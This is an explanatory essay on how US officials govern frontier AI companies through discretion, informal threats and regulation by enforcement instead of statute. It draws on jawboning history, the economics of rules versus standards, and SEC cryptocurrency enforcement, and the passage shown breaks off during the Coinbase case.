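# Governing frontier AI by discretion and threat instead of statute

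## What governing by discretion and threat means

Governing by discretion and threat means steering companies through officials' choices and warnings, without first passing a law for the purpose. In a single letter on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to block only foreign users, so it switched both models off for every customer, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The department said it was worried that foreign military-intelligence services would get hold of the models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department used export-control law in an unprecedented way.

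No federal statute dealt with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. There was still none in the autumn, and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Officials acted without a statute, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the result as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Financial regulators, broadcasting regulators and local police had governed in much the same way for decades before anyone applied the method to AI, and lawyers have argued about it for nearly as long.

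### The basic terms

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. California has one on frontier AI, SB 53. It uses thresholds of about 10²⁶ computing operations in training and $500 million in revenue, according to the news site TensorFeed.

Legal commands can be rules or standards. A rule fixes in advance what the law forbids. From August 2009, US toy-safety law barred strong small magnets from toys for children under 14, so anyone could tell from the box that a magnet set labelled "13+" broke the rule. A standard leaves someone to decide afterwards exactly what is forbidden. The Federal Trade Commission Act has banned unfair and deceptive business practices for more than eighty years, and the law professor Jeff Sovern points out that it contains little more than that on what counts as deceptive. Sovern defends this arrangement on the grounds that some areas of law could hardly work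 any other way.

Discretion is an official's legal freedom to choose whether, when and against whom to act. A traffic officer who stops one speeding car out of ten is using it. Regulators have more discretion because they can also choose how to make policy. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring explain in *Regulation by Enforcement* that US regulators may generally do this by writing a rule, deciding a case themselves or filing a lawsuit, with some exceptions.

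An informal threat is a warning of official action, made outside any rule-making or formal case, to change what a company does. Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, a hostile account from a free-market research centre, describes a private threat and a public one. In January 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, wrote to 78 retailers and threatened action if they were selling rayon clothes as bamboo. Brito found nothing in the letter to show that the agency had evidence against them. In a 2004 speech, Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the customer's right to use any application, although no rule required them to.

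Regulation by enforcement means making policy by suing or charging particular firms under broad existing law instead of first issuing rules. The FCC's next action was an example: it opened an investigation of Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In less than a month, the company signed a settlement and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing or conceding that the FCC had any authority in the matter. According to Brito, the rest of the industry clearly understood the warning.

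Jawboning is official pressure on a private company through informal channels. The term covers argument as well as threats. In the standard example, President Kennedy pressed US steel companies in 1962 to hold down their prices. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) recounts that he used the prospect of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to do it. American law lets officials persuade companies in this way but often bars them from coercing speech.

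### Three methods

The first method is ad hoc enforcement, in which the government takes formal action against one firm and the others have to work out the policy from it. The June letter is an example. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that one company now needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, and does not publish them. Such an act binds the company until the department withdraws it or a court sets it aside.

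Informal threats are not legally binding, and officials like them partly because this leaves a company with no order to appeal against. Many requests that officials call "voluntary" are informal threats. Whether a request is really voluntary depends on whether a company would face consequences for refusing, or whether a sensible manager would expect it to.

Officials can also issue rules whose key terms are deliberately vague, so a company learns where it stands only when an official decides. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of new frontier models and provided for "trusted partners" who would get early access to them. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* found no definition of a trusted partner in the order, and the process for deciding which models it covers may be classified. In August the White House agreed on a fuller framework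 with the leading companies but declined to publish it. Two of its important terms, "national-security risk" and "state-of-the-art", had no clear definition, according to a person who knew about the officials' briefing on it (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Vague wording is weak evidence that officials left a rule vague deliberately, because drafters also leave terms open out of haste or because the technology will have changed within a year. Refusing to release a finished text is stronger evidence of intent, but only of an intent to keep it secret, and officials may have good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret.

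In practice officials combine the methods. Powell's speech helped the industry understand the investigation of Madison River, which in turn gave the speech more weight.

### Borrowed powers

A threat needs something behind it. Bambauer (2024), in *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper*, proposes that courts look at the threat, at the official's authority to make it and at the official's power to carry it out. Authority and power often come apart. An official with no authority over how a lab releases its models may still have the power to cancel the lab's contracts. Five such powers recur in dealings with AI companies and in the older financial cases:

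- Procurement, the government's freedom to choose its suppliers. Whitford (2026) reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was using federal contracts to influence AI developers. The sharpest tool is the supply-chain risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain federal procurement on national-security grounds.
- Export control, whose ordinary purpose is to keep militarily useful goods and know-how away from adversaries. In June 2026 Commerce applied it to people typing questions to a model over the internet.
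- Consumer protection, meaning the FTC Act and similar state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. These laws are broad enough to cover what a chatbot tells a child, or what a company claims about its safety testing.
- Charity law, under which state attorneys general supervise what nonprofits do with their assets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit.
- Bank supervision, which exists to keep banks and insurers sound. A supervisor can lean on them to drop a customer, and so reach an organisation that the supervisor does not regulate at all.

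Using a legal power for something other than its original purpose is not necessarily improper. Legislators write broad powers partly because they cannot foresee every danger, and an official who sees a real danger will use whatever powers the law provides. But the further the use is from the power's purpose, the more doubtful its legality.

### Why a company obeys a demand it could defeat in court

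Suppose a regulator makes a demand with no legal basis, and the company's lawyers are certain that a court would eventually throw it out. Complying costs $100 million. If the company defies the regulator, there is a 30% chance of an official action that costs it $1 billion before any court rules, and it never recovers that money. The expected cost of defiance is 0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million, so the company complies.

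In general, a company that cares only about expected cost complies whenever C < p × L, where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of an official action, and L is the loss before a court rules. The formula does not include the company's chance of winning in court. With these figures, any chance of official action above 10% is enough to make the company comply, so the regulator does not need the chance to be 30%.

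Winning in court matters only if it recovers the loss or stops it early. If the company were certain to win and recover a share r of the loss, defiance would cost 300 × (1 − r), so it would resist only if it expected to recover more than two thirds. It usually can't expect that much, because a court that finds an agency's order unlawful sets the order aside but seldom makes the government pay for customers who left in the meantime. An early injunction helps more. With p at 30%, defiance becomes cheaper than complying if a judge stops the action before losses reach about 333.

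Lakier's history fits this reasoning well. In 1971 the FCC hinted that radio stations could lose their licences for playing songs that glorified drugs, and its staff circulated a list of 22 titles. Stations across the country pulled the songs at once. Dropping 22 records cost them almost nothing, and losing a licence could have ruined them. C was large for the steel companies, since holding prices down hurt their main business, and within a year they had all raised prices again in defiance of Kennedy. In the 1950s police and prosecutors warned booksellers and cinemas off material that was not legally obscene, and they nearly always succeeded. Many of those officials freely admitted that their judgements would not have held up in court.

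Officials can also keep disputes away from the courts. Brito describes how the US Food and Drug Administration sends companies warning letters and has sometimes advised government buyers not to buy from a recipient until it complies. When a company sued, the agency would argue that it was too early for a judge to hear the dispute.

The arithmetic omits that a company expecting many demands has a reason to fight the first one, to show that it will fight, and that a rich company can absorb a loss that would ruin a small one. L may also include things other than money. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the June letter came with a threat of prosecution. Companies estimate p partly from memory, so each time officials punish one company, every other company raises its estimate.

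In all the cases, a company that obeys a demand has judged obeying to be less harmful to itself than the risk of refusing. Its compliance is not evidence that the demand was lawful, wise or foolish, so a regulator cannot cite it as proof of success.

### Four yardsticks

Flexibility is how quickly officials can act and how easily they can change course when the facts change. It is the main attraction of governing by discretion and threat, and the reason *Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends threats in fast-changing industries. The evidence is largely the dates on which officials learned of a danger and acted. It counts in the method's favour if they act soon after learning of a danger, or narrow a measure once the danger has shrunk. Two weeks after the June letter, for example, Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it later withdrew the controls on both models. It counts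 against the method if a measure stays in place after the reason for it has gone, or if preparation would have prevented the emergency. One source told Axios, in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, that an agreed scale for rating the severity of safeguard bypasses might have made the export controls unnecessary. Brito adds that US law already allows emergency rule-making, so the method should be compared with the fastest formal procedure.

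Arbitrariness means that the outcome depends more on who the official or the company is than on what the company did. This standard is broader than the "arbitrary and capricious" test, under which US courts strike down agency decisions that lack adequate reasons, because many of the acts in question never reach a court. For the opposite ideal, Brito draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that government should follow rules "fixed and announced beforehand" so that people can plan. Signs of arbitrariness are missing criteria, reasons that appear only after the decision, and different treatment of similar firms. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the June controls, he reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Giving written reasons and applying the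 same test to a rival are evidence against arbitrariness. Singling out one company proves little unless the product is also examined, because it may be more dangerous than others. Anthropic had itself called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for broad release, as Kahn (2026) recalls in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms, or a favoured few of them, instead of the public. Signs of it can be found in who took part in the discussions, who saw the text and whose competitors ended up worse off. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials went through the August framework, and smaller labs feared that customers would move to "government-approved" models. But the framework also seems to have left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some observers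 thought this would help companies trying to catch up. Capture is less likely where a demand burdens the leaders as much as everyone else, or where the leaders themselves object. The Next Web (2026) reported that executives at frontier labs told Politico in June 2026 that the ad hoc approach did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Statutes are open to the same charge. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it.

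A chilling effect is lawful conduct or speech that people give up for fear of official punishment. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because the evidence is something that did not happen. Anonymous complaints are some evidence, though they are easy to make and companies have their own reasons to make them. PYMNTS reported that one policy adviser who works with major labs said the industry seemed to be "walking on eggshells", and that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers for fear of export controls. Stronger evidence is a change in behaviour soon after a threat, especially if it goes further than officials asked. In 1971, for example, some radio stations stopped playing everything by certain artists, including songs that had nothing to do with drugs. Open criticism and lawsuits are evidence against a chilling effect. Anthropic publicly disputed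 the June order on the day it arrived and was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but a start-up could not withstand the same disputes as a company valued at 965 billion dollars.

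## Why a threat might work better than a rule, and why it might not

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *Agency Threats* that a threat is sometimes better than a rule, depending on how settled the industry is. Most legal scholars instead regard threats as an abuse of power or a symptom of broken rule-making. Brito thinks Wu's idea is dangerous, and his reply disputes each of its premises.

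### The argument for threats, and the reply

When a technology or business model is new, the facts about it are unclear and keep changing. Wu calls this "high uncertainty" and argues that an agency writing a specific rule under it is guessing about the future. Brito agrees that officials know little about such an industry, but points out that they know just as little when they threaten it. A US agency can also learn more by publishing a notice of inquiry, sending staff to investigate, holding workshops, or beginning a rule-making that it can abandon if the problem turns out to be small. Lee (2023) argues in *Beyond APA Section 553* that rule-making itself brings in facts, because the agency has to publish its proposal and invite everyone with an interest to send information.

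Wu argues that a private warning is especially useful when the agency does not know the facts, since it can "simply put a stop to the activity in question". The FTC's letters about bamboo clothing suggest that a warning works well when the company can find out the facts more easily than the agency. A retailer can ask its supplier whether a shirt is rayon far more cheaply than the FTC can test every retailer's stock. A warning works less well when the company can't find out either. An AI lab can test a new model for months and still not know what a determined attacker could do with it, so a warning may stop harmless work along with harmful work.

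Wu also argues that early rules are hard to undo. Rule-making "forces the agencies to make law likely to last a long time", and lawsuits over the new rule add years of uncertainty. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2017) offers some evidence against this. It counted 462 revised rules descended from 183 original ones at three US agencies, about two and a half each. The agencies often revised rules without any formal duty to do so, partly because the groups affected pressed them to. A mistaken rule is therefore less permanent than Wu assumes. But the companies that press hardest for a revision may not want the one the public needs, and an agency can revise a rule twice and still be too slow for an industry that releases new products every few months.

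Wu argues that if an agency waits because it distrusts its own guesses, an industry's habits and business models form with no public say in them. By making a threat, officials can tell companies where they have concerns before those habits harden. Brito objects that economists generally want government to step in only where a market has failed in some identifiable way. Brito argues that officials whose purpose is merely to bring in public opinion could demand almost anything, and could measure success only by whether companies obeyed. Wu concedes that the method "relies on faith that agencies will be good proxies for the public's interest", but Brito says the evidence on regulation has long since destroyed that faith.

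The last premise is that threats are easy to revise. Officials can withdraw one that proves unnecessary, and a company that thinks a threat unjustified can ignore it and see what happens. Brito replies that threats work only if companies have reason to fear them, so effective threats must impose burdens. If officials make more mistakes because each one does less harm, the total harm may be just as great. He also doubts that regulators will readily back down, because they have reputations to protect. The Commerce Department's quick easing of its June letter supports Wu, but withdrawing a demand doesn't bring back a product that a company has dropped in the meantime.

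Michael Powell's "Internet Freedoms" speech is the other main example, and its later history supports both men. The FCC turned the speech into a policy statement in 2005. In 2007 it asked the public whether it could enforce the statement, and in 2008, before that inquiry had finished, it enforced the statement against the cable company Comcast. A federal appeals court overturned the order in 2010 because the FCC lacked authority over Comcast's internet service. Later that year, after public notice and comment, the commission wrote rules with much the same content. A defender of threats can say that the speech protected customers for six years while officials learned what a rule should contain. Brito says the FCC could have opened its inquiry in 2004, and that for those six years companies were following one chairman's opinion.

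Wu concedes that informal methods are "much harder to justify" in a mature, settled industry, where the facts are clearer. He also lists uses of threats that he presumes to be abusive, including threats meant to evade explicit limits that Congress has placed on an agency. Brito objects that no one in this scheme would enforce the list, and that there is no reliable way to tell a settled industry from a changing one. He adds that Powell's speech breaks Wu's rule against evading congressional limits. That is a little unfair, because the FCC lacked clear authority over internet service but Congress had not forbidden it to act.

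Brito's own example of the harm is the company behind Buckyballs, sets of small, strong magnets that two friends began selling as a desk toy in 2009 after investing $2,000. Children swallowed the magnets and suffered blocked intestines. After the Consumer Product Safety Commission contacted the company in March 2010, it took the "13+" labels off its boxes, told buyers to keep the sets away from all children, and recalled earlier stock. In December 2012 it said it would stop selling the magnets. Brito blames the commission's threats for driving it out of business. The case is good evidence that informal pressure can ruin a small company that has already done much of what officials asked, but weaker evidence that the pressure was wrong, because the magnets had injured children and the labels had broken a published rule.

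Frontier AI meets the condition of high uncertainty about as well as any industry could, but it shows no sign of settling. Wu envisaged using threats during a formative period, after which ordinary law would take over, as it eventually did with the internet rules. If the most capable models keep changing every few months, that period has no obvious end, and his argument would justify making the threats permanent.

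### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying a standard

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of working out early or late what the law requires of a company. With a rule, officials do this once, before anyone acts. With a standard, each company does it when deciding how to behave, and a court does it again when judging what the company did. Rules therefore cost more to write than standards but less to follow and apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same conduct comes up often.

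Take some invented figures. Writing a rule costs $10 million and writing a standard $1 million, while each decision costs $50,000 under the rule and $500,000 under the standard, counting the lawyers and experts on every side. The rule costs $9 million more at the start and saves $450,000 a time, so it pays after 20 decisions. In general, with writing costs R and S for the rule and the standard, and costs per decision r and s, the rule is cheaper once the number of decisions n satisfies

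n > (R − S) / (s − r).

A rule could be worthwhile even though frontier AI has few firms, because n is the number of decisions. Five labs that each release four important models a year make 20 release decisions. With these figures, a rule that lasted a year would recover its cost. If the technology made it obsolete after six months, it would have covered only ten decisions and lost money. Whether a rule is worthwhile therefore depends on its subject. A prescribed test of hacking ability might go out of date within months, while a deadline for reporting a serious accident could stand for decades.

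Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. Rules and standards can both be crude, forbidding some harmless conduct and allowing some that is harmful, though people often make this complaint about rules. A rule with a single number, such as a threshold of computing power, usually is crude. But officials can write a more detailed rule if they are willing to put in the effort, and a standard can be crude if courts consider only one or two facts when applying it.

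By this reasoning, an informal threat looks efficient, because officials tell a company in advance what to do, as a rule would, with almost none of the work of writing one. Some of that saving is illusory, though. When a court decides a case under a standard, it publishes its reasons, and the next company knows a little more about what the standard means. A company that gives in privately leaves no published decision, so the next company has to pay its own lawyers to guess what officials want.

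### How a vague demand changes what companies do

Vague legal standards can make companies either more or less careful, according to Calfee and Craswell's 1985 FTC working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. A company that doesn't know how much care a court will require might escape punishment even if it does too little, which weakens its reason to comply. But each extra precaution also makes punishment less likely, so the company may take more precautions than the law was meant to require.

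A small example shows both effects. A company chooses a level of safeguards, x, which costs it x. Under a clear rule it pays a penalty L for certain if x is below 10, and nothing if x is 10 or more. Under a vague rule the penalty is certain up to x = 5, its probability then falls evenly, and it reaches zero at x = 15. The middle of the uncertain range is still 10. Between 5 and 15 the company's expected cost under the vague rule is

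x + L × (15 − x) / 10.

| Safeguards, x | Chance of penalty under the vague rule | Expected cost if L = 20 | Expected cost if L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 100% | 25 | 17 |
| 10 | 50% | 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 0% | 15 | 15 |

Under the clear rule, the company chooses 10 in both cases, since spending 10 is cheaper than paying a penalty of 12 or 20. Under the vague rule with a penalty of 20, it chooses 15. Once x has passed 5, each further unit of safeguards costs 1 and takes 2 off the expected penalty, so the company keeps adding safeguards until it faces no risk of a penalty. With a penalty of 12, it chooses 0, because removing that risk would cost 15 and doing nothing costs 12. Each unit after the fifth would still be worth its cost, since it would take 1.2 off the expected penalty, but the first five would not reduce the penalty.

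No penalty gets this company to choose 10 under the vague rule. If the penalty is below 15, the company gives up, and if it is above 15, the company chooses more than 10. The switch is abrupt because the example spreads the uncertainty evenly, and with a different spread the company might settle somewhere in between. But Calfee and Craswell show that the general problem doesn't depend on an even spread, because even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient, the two errors need not cancel out.

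When a legal standard is uncertain, raising penalties to make up for offenders who escape them can make overcompliance worse, and in some cases the right penalty is smaller than the harm done. Economists used to advise doubling the penalty if only half of offenders pay. If a company pays only for the harm it did beyond the permitted level, the penalty for a slight violation is almost nothing, and an uncertain standard leads only to undercompliance. The pull towards overcompliance is strongest when even a slight violation carries a large penalty. Threats to cancel a contract or take a product off the market fit this description, because the company loses the whole contract or product however narrowly it missed the standard.

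L also differs from one company to the next. A lab with large government contracts may respond to a vague warning by abandoning work that no official objected to, while a developer with little business within the government's reach carries on as before. Officials may then get the most caution from the companies they were least worried about. The model assumes that companies care only about expected profit and leaves out fear, so nervous managers would overcomply more often than its figures imply.

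### Evidence from threatened regulation

Most of the careful studies of threats are about prices, which are easier to measure than safety. The best-documented case is President Clinton's attempt to reform US health care in 1993 and 1994, when drug companies had good reason to expect price controls. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, followed the monthly list prices of 106 best-selling prescription drugs from 1989 to 1996. To separate the effect of the political threat from other changes in the market, they compared companies by how much they had to lose, based on how long their patents still had to run and how much of their revenue came from drugs for the elderly, whom the government could most easily protect through Medicare.

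In March 1993 the pharmaceutical industry's trade association asked the Justice Department to let companies agree to hold price rises to the rate of inflation. The department refused in October. But in the six months to October, 82 of the 162 price changes in the data fell between 4.15% and 4.25%. No earlier half-year had more than one or two at 4.2%. Companies that sold more to the elderly seem to have been more likely to choose the common figure, though the statistical support for this is weak. There was no such pattern for patents. An earlier working paper by Ellison and Wolfram, *Pharmaceutical Prices and Political Activity*, found that companies with longer-lasting patents, and growing political contributions, slowed their price rises more than competitors did in 1992 and 1994.

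The threat changed what companies did without Congress passing the plan, which was dead by September 1994. But consumer price inflation had not been above 4.0% since July 1991, so the companies had coordinated on a figure higher than the inflation rate they had promised to match. The coordination was also clearest in list prices, which were the prices politicians could see. Ellison and Wolfram found much fainter signs of it in what buyers actually paid for antibiotics. Growth in research spending also slowed, by more than growth in sales, perhaps because companies expected price controls on future drugs. A government that judged the threat by list prices would have thought it more successful than it was.

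Ellison and Wolfram also summarise older work. During the oil shocks of the late 1970s, large American oil companies were more likely to hold down the price of home heating oil, relative to the price of the oil they sold to power stations, when the evening news covered the crisis heavily. After politicians threatened to cap credit-card interest rates, bigger card issuers were more likely to cut them. A study of the bread industry found smaller mark-ups where the threat of antitrust enforcement was greater. Two historians of a 1920 petrol shortage suspected the same thing but concluded that it was "nearly impossible to test".

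*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) also surveys research outside pricing, which links official pressure to "voluntary" environmental programmes in the United States and to promises by Swedish textile companies to use less of certain chemicals. Taken together, these studies make it hard to argue that threats do nothing. They are less useful for judging how often threats work, because researchers are less likely to study threats that companies ignored. They also concern conduct that outsiders could observe. A company can cut a list price in a day and anyone can check it, but it is much harder to check whether a lab has made a model safer. The drug companies' example suggests that a lab under threat will first improve whatever officials can see.

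### Capture with a statute and without one

The drug companies also gave more money to politicians. Ellison and Wolfram compared the growth of each company's political spending in 1993 with the remaining life of its patents and found a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of that may come from one company, Amgen, which had the longest patents and had increased its spending by 396%. When they compared only whether companies were above or below the median on each measure, the correlation fell to 0.39. Even so, the spending illustrates one way discretion leads to capture. An official who can threaten an industry and then relent can get paid for relenting, which Fred McChesney, a scholar whom Brito quotes, called "rent extraction". This favors the companies that can afford to pay.

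Secrecy makes the problems with threats worse. Officials and companies lobby each other in the same meetings, so outsiders can seldom tell whether the government has bullied a company or the company has persuaded the government to do something that will hurt its competitors. Álvarez Ugarte examined 92 events from 2021 described in a court decision about the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies, and 67 were emails, calls or meetings. Few of those exchanges would have become public without a lawsuit. The proportion doesn't show how common private contact is in threats generally, because the case was about private pressure and critics have disputed the court's version of events. Álvarez Ugarte proposes that officials and companies keep and regularly disclose records of such contacts.

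Disclosure may not be enough. Tai (2025) builds a mathematical model in which the main danger is that companies will capture elected leaders, and an agency with its own preferences can help prevent this. The government depends on outsiders for key information, as when regulators rely on trials run by a drug company, and an agency that is hard to satisfy can get better information from the company than the leader could. In the model, stricter ethics rules work better than more transparency when the agency itself is at risk of capture. AI labs likewise hold most of the important facts about their models, which is an argument for giving oversight to an expert agency instead of the White House, and for restricting which jobs its officials can take after they leave.

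Opponents of early AI legislation argued in 2026 that a statute would bring its own capture and biased enforcement. The leading companies know the most about a new technology, so they have the most influence over the statute's text and can ask for duties that they already meet and that a start-up could not afford. Because nobody can yet define the danger precisely, the statute will contain broad terms, which officials can enforce against companies they dislike. Those officials would then have lasting legal authority from Congress, where previously they could only make threats. And once companies have spent heavily on complying, they have a reason to defend the statute against repeal.

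Supporters of legislation reply that this is an argument against writing technical rules too early, and that a statute can set up a process instead. It could name the agency that may act against a dangerous model, require written reasons, give the company a quick hearing before a judge, and make any emergency order expire after a fixed number of days unless the agency renews it in public. None of this requires knowing what models will be able to do in two years. The agency could keep the technical tests in a separate document and revise them as needed.

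The reply is stronger against the fear of locking in mistakes than against the fear of capture. Large companies can more easily pay people to attend hearings and consultations, and an agency that follows a procedure can still pick its targets unfairly. But a small lab that receives a written order with reasons can compare its treatment with a rival's and take the comparison to a judge, neither of which is usually possible for a lab that gets only a phone call.

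## The US securities regulator and cryptocurrency

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US markets in shares, bonds and other investments. From 2017 until early 2025, it made most of its cryptocurrency policy by taking action against individual companies. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin are digital assets whose ownership is recorded in a ledger shared by a network of computers. Congress passed no major law on them until 2025, so the SEC relied on statutes from 1933 and 1934.

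Most of the disputes were about whether a company had sold its token as a "security". If it had, it needed to register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed information about its business, and a platform where people traded the token had to register as a securities exchange. Otherwise, the SEC had little authority over the company.

In July 2017 the SEC published a report on The DAO, an investment fund run by software, and concluded that its tokens were securities. The SEC did not charge anyone, so the report served as a warning to the industry. The SEC later applied the same legal test "mostly in the context of enforcement actions", according to *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which it issued with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator.

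### An older complaint

People complained about "regulation by enforcement" at the SEC long before crypto existed. In the mid-1970s, the agency's enforcement staff charged companies with hiding foreign bribes from their shareholders, although no US statute yet banned the bribes themselves. Hundreds of companies investigated their own payments and disclosed them in the hope of lenient treatment. Congress banned foreign bribery in 1977. This is about the best example in favor of regulation by enforcement, because the cases exposed a problem and a statute soon followed.

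Roberta Karmel, who became a commissioner that year, criticised the agency in *Regulation by Prosecution* (1982) for using cases against individual companies to extend the law. Harvey Pitt, a former SEC general counsel who later became its chairman, and Karen Shapiro took up the subject in *Securities Regulation by Enforcement* (1990). A large part of the problem is that most companies settle, so judges seldom have reason to examine the SEC's legal theory closely.

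### The Howey test

The Securities Act of 1933 includes "investment contracts" in its list of securities but does not define them. The definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove. Most buyers lived outside Florida and knew nothing about growing fruit. A sister company offered to tend the trees for ten years, pool the crop and pay each owner a share of the net profit. The court decided that the two deals, on paper a land sale and a service agreement, were together a security.

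Under the Howey test, an investment contract exists when people

1. invest money,
2. in a common enterprise,
3. expecting profits,
4. from the efforts of others.

The court's original test required profits to come "solely" from the efforts of others. Lower courts have since relaxed this, so it is enough if other people do the essential managerial work. The court chose a standard so that promoters could not escape by inventing a new kind of scheme. It also refused to excuse a company that had made an honest mistake about the law. Judges disagreed about how to apply the test even in the case that created it. Justice Frankfurter dissented because two lower courts had found no investment contract and nine of the 51 buyers had not taken the service agreement.

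The SEC's case against LBRY, a small New Hampshire company that built a video-sharing network, shows how the test applies to a token. Users could spend LBRY Credits on publishing videos or tipping the people who made them. The SEC sued in March 2021 without alleging fraud. LBRY did not contest the first two elements, since buyers had paid money and the value of everyone's credits depended on the same network. It argued that many people bought credits to use them. In November 2022 a federal judge ruled for the SEC, finding that a token could have a use and still be sold as an investment. LBRY had told buyers that its work could make the credits more valuable, and it had kept hundreds of millions of them, which gave it an obvious reason to raise the price.

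The final penalty was only about $112,000, but LBRY announced in 2023 that it was closing with debts it could not pay. In March 2026 the SEC named LBRY Credits as an example of a "digital commodity", which is not itself a security. That does not strictly contradict the court's ruling, because a company can sell an ordinary asset through an investment contract, as Howey did with orange trees. But LBRY's founders probably could not have worked out this distinction in advance from the 1946 Howey decision.

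### Why an agency can choose cases over rules

The SEC's freedom to proceed in this way rests largely on a case about the Federal Water Service Corporation, whose managers bought its preferred shares while the SEC was reviewing plans to reorganise it. The purchases would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. No rule forbade the purchases, and nobody accused the managers of fraud, but the SEC refused to let them convert the shares on the same terms as other investors.

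In 1943 the Supreme Court rejected the SEC's order because the earlier court decisions the agency cited did not support the principle it drew from them. The Court held that judges must assess an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave. The SEC then reached the same result, this time relying on its experience of reorganisations and the purposes of the statute. The Court upheld the new order in 1947, in the second *Chenery* decision.

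The court gave three reasons why an agency might need to decide a matter without a rule: it could not have foreseen the problem, it has too little experience to commit itself to a fixed rule, or the problem varies too much from case to case. A new principle adopted this way would apply to past conduct, but the court pointed out that this is true whenever a court decides a question for the first time. The harm of applying the principle retroactively has to be weighed against the harm of letting the conduct go unpunished. The choice between a general rule and individual cases therefore lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

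All three of the court's reasons applied to crypto in 2017. It is harder to argue that the SEC still had too little experience in 2023, after six years of cases. The opinion also advised agencies to fill gaps in a statute through rules for the future "as much as possible", but people who cite it in favour of enforcement tend to omit this advice.

Lawson and Postell (2024) argue that lawyers have seriously overread the decision, and that the Constitution should create a strong presumption against agencies making law in individual cases. They also note that the decision's foundations were weak, since only four justices joined the opinion. Their argument has more force where an agency decides the case itself. In the biggest crypto cases, the SEC had to sue in federal court, where a judge decided what the law meant and could rule against the agency.

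### Ripple

Ripple Labs is a San Francisco payments company that funded itself partly by selling XRP, a token its founders had helped create in 2012. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple and two of its executives for selling more than $1.3 billion of XRP without registration. The SEC did not allege fraud, and people had been trading XRP openly for about seven years. In 2018 a senior SEC official, William Hinman, had said in a speech that current sales of ether, a larger token, were not securities transactions. Ripple could reasonably ask why XRP had not received the same assurance.

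XRP lost more than half its value within about ten days, and Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, suspended trading in it the following month. Many of those who lost money were ordinary holders, whom the SEC's registration rules are supposed to protect. They had to wait two and a half years for a judge to rule on whether the SEC was right.

In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres gave a split decision:

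| How Ripple distributed XRP | Amount | Investment contract? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sales to institutions | $728.9 million | Yes | Buyers knew they were paying Ripple, which told them its work would raise XRP's value |
| Sales on exchanges | $757.6 million | No | Trading was anonymous, so buyers could not know whether they were paying Ripple |
| Payments to employees and others | $609 million | No | The recipients had not invested money |

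The decision extended the protection of securities law to hedge funds but not to small investors buying on an exchange, which is roughly the reverse of the law's purpose. Within three weeks Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same New York court, declined to follow it. His case concerned Terraform Labs, whose tokens collapsed in 2022, wiping out about $40 billion of market value. Rakoff thought it made no difference whether someone bought from the company or through an exchange.

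Torres rejected Ripple's argument that it had lacked fair notice about the institutional sales, finding that earlier court decisions gave a reasonable company enough guidance. In August 2024 she ordered Ripple to pay about $125 million and barred it from violating the registration law again. The SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion. Both the SEC and Ripple appealed.

After the SEC's leadership changed in January 2025, the agency and Ripple agreed that Ripple would pay only $50 million and that they would ask the court to lift its order against future violations. Torres refused twice, because the parties could not cancel a final judgment simply by agreeing to. Both sides dropped their appeals in August 2025, leaving her penalty and order in force. After almost five years of litigation, the industry still had no binding appellate ruling on the question that mattered most to it, whether anonymous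 exchange sales can be investment contracts.

### Coinbase

Coinbase went public in April 2021, after the SEC reviewed a long document describing the company's business. In July 2022, Coinbase petitioned the agency to write rules on when securities law applied to digital assets. The SEC had not answered by June 2023, when it sued Coinbase in New York for operating as an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. The complaint named 13 tokens that the SEC considered securities.

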